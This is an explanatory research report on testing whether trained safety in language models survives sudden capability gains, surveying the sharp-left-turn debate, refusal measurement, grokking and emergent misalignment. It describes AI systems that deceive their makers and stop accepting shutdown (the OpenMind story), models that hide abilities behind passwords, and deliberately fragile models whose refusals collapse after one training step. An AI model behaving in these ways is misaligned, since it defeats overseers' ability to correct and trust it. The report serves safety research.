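# Simulating capability jumps in today's AI models to test whether trained alignment survives them

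## What is a capability jump, and why simulate one?

A capability jump is a large rise in what an AI model can do over a short stretch of training or after a single change to its setup. A model might go from failing most competition mathematics problems to solving them after some extra training, or it might gain access to a search engine and become able to answer questions about events not covered in its training text. Developers also train their models to behave safely, for example by refusing to help someone build a weapon or by being honest about their own actions. Some researchers expect that this trained behaviour will not survive a big enough jump, while others expect it to carry over fairly well. One way to investigate this on a small scale is to give an existing safety-trained model a new ability and check whether it still behaves as it did before.

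Nobody seems to have published that experiment with a truly abrupt gain in capability. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, and understanding them requires some background on how developers build language models and on the argument that alignment might not survive a capability jump.

### How a model gets its abilities and its safety training

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text and does little else reliably. If it is given a question, it may answer it or it may write more questions.

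Several further kinds of training turn the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and pushes the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a computer can check the answers, as with sums or programs that must pass tests, developers can grade huge numbers of attempts without human help. This is a large part of why RL has become the main way laboratories add skills.

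Safety training uses the same tools on different material. Developers add harmful requests with refusals as the answers to the example data, mark the refusal as the better answer in a pair, or reward it in RL. They aim to instill safety dispositions, meaning trained tendencies to behave safely. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training with others at deployment and with monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. This report is about the safeguards in training.

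A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in this process. Some developers of open models publish a series of checkpoints, so outside researchers can compare the copies from before and after a skill-building stage to see whether it changed the model's behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does to language models, relied on such series. There is no single standard order in which developers train skills and safety. For OLMo 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, the developers released the base model and then copies after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after RL. For Apertus 1.5 8B, RL comes before preference tuning, and a final alignment stage follows both. The OLMo 3 family has two lines that start from the same base model, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation, and a separate variant in which the developers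 applied RL to the base model without supervised fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, also divides the training of the base model into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer inputs.

What researchers most often compare is refusal, which means declining to help with a harmful request. It is easy to count. Run a fixed list of harmful requests through the model, have a person or another model judge each reply, and work out the attack success rate (ASR):

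ASR = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests made

If a model answers 10 of 200 such requests, its ASR is 5%. If it answers 60 of the same 200 after gaining a new skill, its ASR has risen to 30% and its refusals have weakened. The term "attack success rate" comes from work on jailbreaks, where an attacker disguises the request, but researchers also use it for plain requests. The figure depends heavily on the list of requests and on the judge, so comparing results before and after the change within one study is much more informative than comparing results between studies.

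### The argument for a sharp left turn

The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He expects that at some point one team's system will start to generalize far outside the situations it trained on, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it will probably need no explicit training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He predicts that at the same time its alignment (roughly, the fit between what the system pursues and what its makers intended) will prove shallow and fail to generalize.

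His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for one thing, passing on genes, by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which served that purpose well in the ancestral environment. Humans later became clever enough to understand genetic fitness and pursue it deliberately, but instead they invented condoms and kept on liking good food.

Soares expects competence to carry over through a capability jump even when alignment does not. He pictures competence as a well that systems slide into from many starting points, because very different training tasks share one logical structure and so teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. A system can use that competence for many different goals, though, and he sees no comparable well that draws its goals towards its makers' goals. Growing skill at pursuing goals also puts growing pressure on a trained habit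 of accepting shutdown, since a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody switches it off.

He tells a story about a fictional team called OpenMind. The team uses video games and simulations to train its systems to pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. This works, and the team decides that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through a capability jump. It was trained not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still holds because it helps the system think. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to deceive the team where deception is useful.

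*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a more recent essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, explains the same asymmetry with a more everyday mechanism. A capable system's mistakes about the world cause failures that lead it to correct them, but flaws in its goals don't. For example, a model might pick up from flawed data the habit of guessing that answers to logarithm problems begin with a 2. Eventually code that depends on an answer breaks, and the model finds the error and learns to ignore the habit. If flawed niceness training also taught the model to value making people dependent on it, no code would break. Whether the model tried to drop that trait would depend on what it already valued, which would include the trait itself.

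All this is hard to test as one lump. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, split it into claims that can be true or false separately:

- **Capabilities generalize far.** An AI system performs well in many domains that its training did not target. Two optional additions make this more dangerous: the domains all improve at the same time, and they do so in an abrupt transition.
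- **Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition.** The methods suited earlier versions of the technology, and the new system gets its ability from something new or is simply at a qualitatively higher level.
- **Humans cannot intervene.** Either the change is too fast for them to notice, or they notice and cannot make progress on alignment in time.

In a later note under the post, a co-author wrote that a more widely shared account of AI risk needs the far-reaching generalization and the failure to intervene, but only a weak form of the claim about techniques. The strong form, that existing techniques are fundamentally inadequate for the new system, is specific to the sharp left turn, and the co-author did not expect most disasters to need it.

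### Reasons to expect alignment to hold

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out both sides of the dispute at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He ends up closer to the pessimists but treats the optimists fairly, and much of the optimists' case comes from two of the writers he answers.

In a 2023 essay, Quintin Pope criticized the evolution analogy. Animals learn during their lives far faster than natural selection changes their genes, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Culture let humans pass on some of that learning. Even if only one part in ten thousand is passed on, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than genes change. On this account, the human leap happened because culture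 preserved some of the learning that had been almost entirely lost each generation. AI developers already put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result, so Pope sees no hidden billionfold speedup that a future system could suddenly gain.

Pope also listed eight alignment methods, including RL from human feedback, alongside eleven recent capability advances, such as better rules for balancing model size against data and systems that look up documents while they write. He expected no catastrophic interference between any method and any advance, only breakage that ordinary engineering can fix. This forecast offers limited reassurance because all eleven advances were fairly incremental. He allowed for fast progress, either from AIs that do AI research or from AIs that refine their own training data. He thought the data route was riskier because a model gets its values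 much more from data than from architecture.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he objects that Pope explains how humans pass ideas on and leaves out how they judge which ideas hold up and keep building on the good ones without end. An AI that could do all of this by itself would keep discovering options that nobody had in mind during its training. In January 2025, before AI systems began to settle famous open conjectures, Byrnes thought public models did not yet have this ability to any significant degree, though he warned that his information might be hours out of date.

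The other optimistic argument is that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the reverse of the slogan. Byrnes uses himself as an example: he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can have preferences about things far beyond their abilities, so if developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences should cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

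The argument he is summarizing comes largely from Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), which argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In machine learning, the reward model (the component that scores outputs during RL) is often a small addition to a much larger network and still works. Language models also pick up a decent grasp of human values from ordinary text, because people often write about their values. Finally, a system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but there is no similarly easy fallback for a system that is unsure how to do something.

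These are good reasons to think that a more capable model will know what people want, but weaker reasons to think that it will act on that knowledge, and the two camps disagree mainly about the second point. Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how training instils values in an agent, and that an agent that optimizes hard against its reward model may find the model's blind spots. Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends on how autonomous the AI is. If humans stay involved at nearly every step, they can say what they think of each new option as it arises, and the optimistic argument looks sound. If an AI learns by itself for a long time, the outcome depends on whether its obedience was robust to begin with. He expects that developers will eventually build such autonomous AIs, and he leans pessimistic, "although who knows."

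### What a simulated jump can test

Whether capabilities will generalize far, and whether humans could step in if they did, are questions about systems that may not exist yet. But researchers can use a weaker model to test the claim that earlier alignment techniques fail during a capability jump. If the claim is right, a model trained to be safe should lose that safety when it becomes much more capable. The basic test is to measure refusal at one checkpoint, add the new capability, and measure refusal again. Any loss of safety would then occur in a model too weak to do much harm.

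Pope proposed something very close to this in the same essay. He suggested picking an alignment technique and a capability technique at random from his two lists and checking whether adding the capability makes the alignment technique less effective. He called such measurements very important, though he was optimistic about the result. Krakovna and colleagues supply ideas for what to add. In one of their scenarios, a model gains access to memory, its knowledge grows, and past some critical point the alignment schemes that had seemed to work stop working. In another, an explanation of how to reason step by step switches the model into a much faster way of thinking. They also describe a model that improves steadily at many things but is held back by one missing skill. When it gains that skill, everything else becomes more useful at once. Developers already make changes of roughly this kind.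 According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's international report, capability gains come increasingly from post-training, the refinement of models after their initial training.

Soares said in advance which observations he would not count as evidence against his view. They include language models learning to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and models improving on various alignment metrics before the sharp left turn, which he expects to happen and to create a false sense of security. He admitted that this puts him in an awkward position, since most of the early warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, and sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He said he could be moved by a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines his model, or by AI systems passing certain capability thresholds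 without a turn, though he could not specify those thresholds beforehand and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. Full superintelligence without a turn would also convince him, but too late to matter.

So a simulated jump in which refusal holds up would probably do little to change Soares's view, and Byrnes has argued, in a reply under his own review, that nobody can resolve the dispute by observing models from before the turn. The experiments are a stronger test of the optimists' view. Pope predicted that alignment techniques would mostly survive new capabilities, in both current and future systems. A model that reliably lost its refusals whenever it gained a skill would be evidence against that prediction, provided that the new skill caused the loss, rather than the extra training that came with it.

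## What would a laboratory test of a capability jump look like?

A test of whether safety survives a new ability has to measure both safety and ability, before and after the gain. In order, a team would:

1. choose a model that has finished its safety training and whose weights are public, so that the team can train it further;
2. measure how well the model performs the target skill, and measure its safety dispositions, for example its ASR on a fixed list of harmful requests;
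3. give the model the skill;
4. confirm that the skill appeared, and see how suddenly;
5. measure the dispositions again, on the old list and on harmful tasks that the model could not have completed before.

A quick version of the test is most likely to go wrong at step 5. Rerunning only the old list shows whether the model still refuses things it could already do before the jump. It misses requests that used to be harmless because the model would have failed at them, and the worry about capability jumps is largely about those.

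*Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling advanced AI, explains why a laboratory test would use a stand-in for the real situation. If people rely on an AI to turn down a chance to seize control, they cannot safely test whether it will, because the test would have to give it a real chance.

Explicit proposals for such tests are scarce. Apart from Pope's idea of pairing alignment techniques with capability techniques, the clearest is a draft post by the LessWrong user walking_mushroom, *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* It suggests taking rough proxies for better generalization, such as a model fine-tuned on code or one trained to reason in steps, and testing whether they respond differently to alignment training. Because the capability gain comes before the alignment training, this tests whether alignment methods still work on a more capable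 model, whereas the five steps above test whether existing alignment survives the gain. The user expects much of this work to be difficult outside the frontier laboratories, which keep their training recipes secret.

Others have proposed parts of this test. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, recommends checking at every model update whether safety is preserved, separately from assessing capability gains. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, name survival under later capability-focused RL as an important next question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes "simulated generalisation experiments" that could use weaker models, but these would test whether research skill carries over to new problems, not whether trained alignment survives a capability jump.

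### Why good behaviour beforehand guarantees nothing

It would save a lot of work if a model that behaved well before an update were bound to behave at least fairly well after it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that there is no such bound. They start from a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y is an answer that the model should never give. A model f is aligned in the static sense if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. Now take a dataset V and train the model on it for one step:

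θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error that training tries to reduce, ∇L for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α for the step size. The model is robustly aligned for V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, whatever the step size. The theorem is that, for any non-empty O and V and under mild technical conditions, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and even unlimited queries to the model cannot establish robust alignment.

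The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy model that outputs w₂ × w₁ × x behaves the same with both weights at 1 as with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, because the product of the weights is 1 in both cases. Suppose that, on the training data, the gradient of the loss with respect to this product is 1, and the step size is 0.01. One training step then lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. If both weights start at 1, each drops to 0.99 and the product drops to about 0.98. If they start at 10 and 0.1, w₁ hardly changes, but w₂ drops by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, making the product zero. The same training step barely changes one model and makes the other output zero for every input, even though no test of their outputs beforehand could have distinguished them.

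In a real network the two weights are large matrices, W₂ and W₁. Since (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁, any invertible matrix A can be inserted without changing any output. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that one step on V produces a forbidden answer of their choice. According to their short summary of the work, one step can release up to h − 1 forbidden answers at once in a layer with h hidden units.

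This result shows only that such a model can exist. Ordinary training may never produce one. To test whether language models can behave this way, the team deliberately built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. One term of the training objective favoured safe answers from the model as it stood, and the other favoured harmful answers after a simulated training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples.

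Before the step, a judge model rated 95% of the fragile Llama's answers to AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions, as safe. After one real step on the harmless examples, it rated 9% as safe. The fragile model's accuracy on trivia questions also dropped from 55% to 6%, because it now gave dishonest answers. The original Llama stayed at 97% safe throughout. When the step used school maths problems instead, the fragile model's safety rating fell only to 92%, so the trigger mostly needed data similar to what the team had used to build it. The maths problems were the closest the experiment came to teaching a new skill.

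Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility is common in standard training, but less extreme cases do occur without anyone planting them. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model to reproduce the answers it would have given with an extra cue in its prompt, using 20 harmful requests that it already refused or answered safely. With the single word "Excellent" as the cue, one version of the procedure raised Qwen3 14B's compliance with 440 other unsafe requests from 31% to 97%, while its performance on maths and instruction-following held up. Training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not have this effect in preliminary runs, so further training does not automatically cause the loss. Because a model can lose most of its refusals without gaining any ability, the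 test has to measure both refusals and ability.

### Ways to give a model a new ability

Researchers have at least six ways to carry out step 3, and they differ in what kind of jump they produce.

| Method | New ability, or one already there? | How abrupt? | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training until a sudden breakthrough (grokking) | New | Very, after a long plateau | Yes |
| Distilling a skill from a stronger model | Mostly new | Depends on the amount of data | Yes |
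| RL on a task | Often strengthens something the model can occasionally do | Usually gradual | Yes |
| Injecting knowledge through fine-tuning on documents | New | Grows with the data | Yes |
| Adding a scaffold, such as search | New to the system; may also bring out latent skill | Immediate | No |
| Restoring a deliberately hidden ability | Already there | Sometimes a single example is enough | Yes with fine-tuning, no with a password |

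RL has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds, so experimenters who want near-zero initial ability may need to begin with worked examples. With distillation, the student may pick up the teacher's habits along with the skill, including how it responds to harmful requests. Distillation can also reduce abilities the student already has. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training a small model on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 lowered its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, while training it on its own rewrites of the same material preserved more of its score.

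Scaffolds, the software built around a model, are attractive for this test because the model itself doesn't change, so further training cannot have caused any loss of safety. *The Agency Overhang*, a forum essay, argues that the right scaffold may quickly give language models the ability to plan and carry out long tasks, and that this could look like a sharp left turn.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well. Prompts that supply the ability themselves, such as one containing a dictionary for a translation task, do not count. To create a gap between what a model exhibits and what it possesses, the researchers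 trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. For example, a model with seven billion weights learned to write code like a one-billion-weight model unless it saw the password.

They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, sometimes ones hidden behind a different password. *The elicitation game* describes a later method of hiding abilities that better resists this kind of recovery.

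Greenblatt and colleagues studied how well developers can uncover hidden abilities, but their models would also suit a safety test. A team could lock an ability behind a password, carry out safety training while the model acts weak, and then supply the password. The model would become far more able from one prompt to the next with no change in its weights. The weakness is that the ability was in the weights all along, where safety training could have affected it. A harder test would use a skill that the model really lacked during safety training and gained afterward.

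### Confirming that a jump happened

The model should start with near-zero ability because a gain from 40% to 70% may only refine a skill it already has. But a low score can also hide an existing skill. The password work suggests an easy way to check, which is to fine-tune a spare copy of the model on a handful of good examples. If the score rises sharply, the model already had the ability.

Afterwards, researchers should test the model on tasks it did not train on, preferably from a different source, in case it has memorized the style of one dataset. They also need many checkpoints, since a score that goes from 2% to 70% over training could have climbed steadily or leapt in the last tenth. All-or-nothing scoring can also exaggerate a jump. If the model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its reliability on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from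 about 11% to 60%. Giving partial credit would show a much smoother improvement.

The test should also track the model's other abilities, because a damaged model can behave strangely for reasons unrelated to its values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of behaviour changes after fine-tuning, flags any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below its base model's. In its data, larger drops in ability tended to come with larger behavioural shifts, though the correlations were weak (−0.27 for hallucination and −0.16 or weaker for the others). *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) added alignment-focused data to an RL run and tested science, maths and coding throughout, against a baseline that used the same amount of computing. By the end, the model with the alignment data matched or beat the baseline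 on all of them.

### What to measure besides refusal

After a capability jump, a model could still refuse to explain how to build bombs but start lying about its work. According to the forum post *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, an AI in a sharp left turn starts to exploit flaws in its alignment. Tests should therefore put the model in situations where its new skill lets it cheat, then ask it what it did.

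Anthropic, which develops Claude, notes in a summary of its work on automated alignment research that deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks all have public benchmarks. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), sensibly recommends that a second benchmark test the same mechanism in a different domain or in fresh scenarios. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

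The test should include acceptance of shutdown, because Soares expects that disposition to fail, and restraint with dangerous tools. *PropensityBench* (2025) has 5,874 simulated scenarios that test whether a model would use dangerous capabilities if it had them, and at what level of pressure its restraint fails. Because the tools are simulated, researchers can run the same scenarios before and after a capability gain. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* tests another disposition, preferring a modest safe payoff to a gamble on a huge one. Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of situations with astronomical stakes before training, and in around 70% after training on small stakes only.

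### Three ways safety can fail

A rising ASR can have several explanations. The model may have lost the disposition, or it may still have it but something else now overrides it. Or the disposition may never have extended to the new ability, in which case the gain only exposed a gap that was already there.

De la Fuente and Conmy probably found a case of erasure. They took a Qwen3-32B model whose alignment training had made it less prone to murder and exfiltration in simulated scenarios, and trained it further on its own answers to ordinary questions. The further training restored its GPQA score, which the alignment training had lowered, but at the worst point the bad behaviour returned 88% of the way to the base model's level. In a version that was also trained on documents about the intended values before its alignment training, the bad behaviour returned only 39% of the way. Each figure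 comes from a single run, and the experiment does not settle whether the further training erased the aligned behaviour or only suppressed it.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of overriding in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They taught a model a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of those examples were replaced with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet it could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often in conversation. It also became sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more readily as following it became more expensive. In a related RL experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter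 word for word in its written reasoning before choosing profit anyway.

In the same study, a disposition extended only partly. The team demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning, while the other two appeared only in documents. The larger model complied with those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly.

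Researchers can start to tell these failures apart by retesting the old harmful requests. If the model still refuses them at the old rate and fails only on newly possible ones, its disposition to refuse probably never extended to the new requests. If refusal has weakened on the old requests too, researchers can remind the model of its rules, or remove whatever incentive competes with them, and see whether refusal comes back. The measurement taken before the jump has to count attempts as well as successes, because a model that tried to help and produced nonsense was not refusing.

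In the hardest cases, a team can compare relearning speed by giving a few examples of refusal to both the damaged model and a model that never had safety training. If the damaged model learns to refuse much faster, some of its old disposition survived.

### An imagined experiment

Suppose a team invents a programming language called Tarn, which controls the valves and alarms of a fictional chemical plant. No model has seen it, and a harmful Tarn program can't hurt anyone. All the numbers that follow are invented.

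The team picks an open model with eight billion weights. The model answers 10 of 200 ordinary harmful requests. It solves 3 of 300 Tarn problems, and a spare copy fine-tuned on four worked examples does no better, so the ability isn't latent. The team also writes 100 harmful Tarn requests, such as one for a routine that holds a relief valve shut while reporting it open. The model refuses 30 and attempts the other 70, but none of its programs run.

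Next the model studies a Tarn manual with worked examples, then goes through RL in which an interpreter checks its programs. At successive checkpoints it solves 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 68% and 74% of the problems. This counts as a capability jump because the score rises suddenly, the final model also solves 65% of problems by a different writer, and its general knowledge and maths scores have barely moved.

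The team then repeats the safety tests. The model answers 12 of the 200 ordinary harmful requests, about as many as before. It refuses 28 of the harmful Tarn requests and attempts 72, also close to the earlier result, but 49 of its programs now work. The model never recognised most of these requests as dangerous, and it can now fulfil many of them. A team that reran only the ordinary requests would have reported that safety survived the jump.

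Suppose the model had instead answered 80 of the 200 ordinary requests after training, an ASR of 40%. If a one-line reminder of its safety rules cut that to 7%, the team would suspect overriding. If reminders had no effect and the model relearned refusal no faster than one without safety training, erasure would be more likely. Neither finding would show that learning Tarn was the cause. To test that, the team would need to give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on a language it already knew, then check whether its refusals had also fallen.

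## Can grokking-style training produce a sudden gain, and does safety change with it?

The invented Tarn experiment needed a model whose performance stays near zero for most of its training and then improves sharply. The best-known example of this pattern is grokking, in which a network makes little progress on unseen cases for a long time and then masters them suddenly. Researchers first saw it in networks far smaller than any chatbot, and in 2025 a team reported something similar in a language model.

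### Grokking in small networks

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks with about 400,000 weights to fill in the blanks of a table. One table held the results of division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network saw half of the entries and had to predict the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could only learn how the numbers relate from patterns in the table.

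Within 1,000 training steps, the network correctly predicted nearly all the entries in the half of the table it trained on. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. In one task where the network saw 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait for high accuracy on unseen entries by 40–50%.

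The leading explanation is a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training minimizes:

L = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. One circuit memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both get every training example right, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit forms faster and dominates at first. Once the general circuit has formed, training shifts weight to it because this reduces the penalty, and accuracy on unseen cases rises.

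On this account, a memorizing circuit has to store every extra example while a general rule does not, so memorizing should be more efficient below some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues tested two new predictions that follow from this. They took a network that had already grokked, kept training it on a much smaller dataset, and saw its accuracy on unseen cases collapse, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network settled at 83% accuracy on unseen cases. So further training can destroy a general rule a network has learned, even when it uses only a subset of the original examples. The same might happen to a general habit of refusing, though these experiments involved only small algorithmic tasks.

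Grokking is also less abrupt inside the network than in its scores. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that small networks perform modular addition by converting it into rotation around a circle. Measurements during training showed that this mechanism strengthened gradually, and that the network later removed its memorizing components.

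Nobody has shown that the numbers from these experiments carry over to large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that pretraining differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. They add that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed domains such as arithmetic tables, although general-purpose language models have shown similar behavior.

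### A breakthrough in a language model

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) came closest to producing a capability jump on demand. They tested whether RL can teach a language model a new skill or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. For this they built DELTA, a collection of programming problems sorted into families that each test one skill.

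Sun and colleagues' main test used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The factory's machines can remove a colour from the front of the tape or add one at the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion weights, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

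RL normally gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training method used here compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when every attempt scores zero. Partial credit for each test passed let the model start learning, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

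Combining the two rewards worked. The team first trained the model with partial credit, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model could solve the whole problem family.

The same plateau and breakthrough appeared in a 14-billion-weight Nemotron model, and in Qwen on two other kinds of problem. In one of those runs, performance collapsed when training continued after the breakthrough. Replaying the model's earlier successes made the breakthrough come sooner. The recipe failed on a harder family of problems called PREPEND, where the model never produced a fully correct program.

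To see how far a new skill transfers, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on 6,000 easy problems that asked for programs simulating bouncing balls. The model could already solve a few of them, so it needed no warm-up. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The team then tested it on other problems:

| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the same difficulty | 70–85% |
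| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two trained skills combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70%, from near zero |
| Problems that need a new approach, such as perfectly repeating paths | Near zero |

This is a real gain, but a much narrower one than the sharp left turn that Soares predicts. It also differs from the original grokking, because the small networks had perfect scores on their training examples throughout the plateau, while Qwen was failing its training problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of plateaus like this when RL mixes short and long problems. Until the model can reliably get every step of a long problem right, its few rewards on long problems come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Training on short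 problems keeps improving the model's internal features even after it has mastered those problems, but the improvement shows up on long problems only after a delay.

Sun and colleagues were studying programming skill, and their experiments did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests after the breakthrough.

### Are the jumps real?

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a leap, as in the earlier ten-step example. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection in 2023 to claims of "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that the choice of metric creates these jumps and that improvement is smooth and predictable when measured with continuous metrics.

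Other researchers have found jumps that persist under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), followed models through pretraining on two multiple-choice exams. Besides accuracy, they tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

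For each question i and answer option j, ŷ is the model's probability for that option, and y is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. A model whose confidence in the right answer rises slowly from 10% to 40% would improve steadily on this measure, even if its accuracy did not change. All three measures improved markedly only after the model's pretraining error fell below a threshold.

Evidence from large collections of models points the other way. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), one analysis compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no classic sharp transition on any of them. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

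Studies should report a continuous measure alongside the pass rate. In the Manufactoria experiment, this could be the share of tests passed, which rose during the warm-up while almost no program was fully correct. Some of the model's progress therefore came before the breakthrough. A jump in the pass rate can still matter for safety when partial success is harmless, as with the harmful Tarn programs that failed to run.

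The model may also have had the ability already without showing it. Solving nothing in 128 attempts is strong evidence that the model could not do the task when simply asked, but Greenblatt and colleagues recovered hidden abilities with a single good demonstration. A hidden ability is unlikely here because the puzzle language was invented, and fine-tuning a spare copy of the model on a few worked solutions would test for one.

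### When misalignment appears during training

No grokking study measured refusal, but one study compared when models gained a new skill with when they lost alignment. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions.

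Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated this on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, as a control for the effects of code training in general. For the open models, they saved a checkpoint every five steps in runs of about 40 steps.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and asked it to complete 240 neutral sentences whose completions could reveal bad intentions. One DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". The copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

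The models mostly learned the skill before they became misaligned. Each open model had up to two runs, with different random seeds, and seven runs ended in misalignment. In those seven, the models had learned 93% of the skill on average by the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment. The lowest share was 75%, in a run of Qwen3-235B. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the skill in one run and all of it in the other. Smaller losses of alignment could have begun earlier without being statistically significant.

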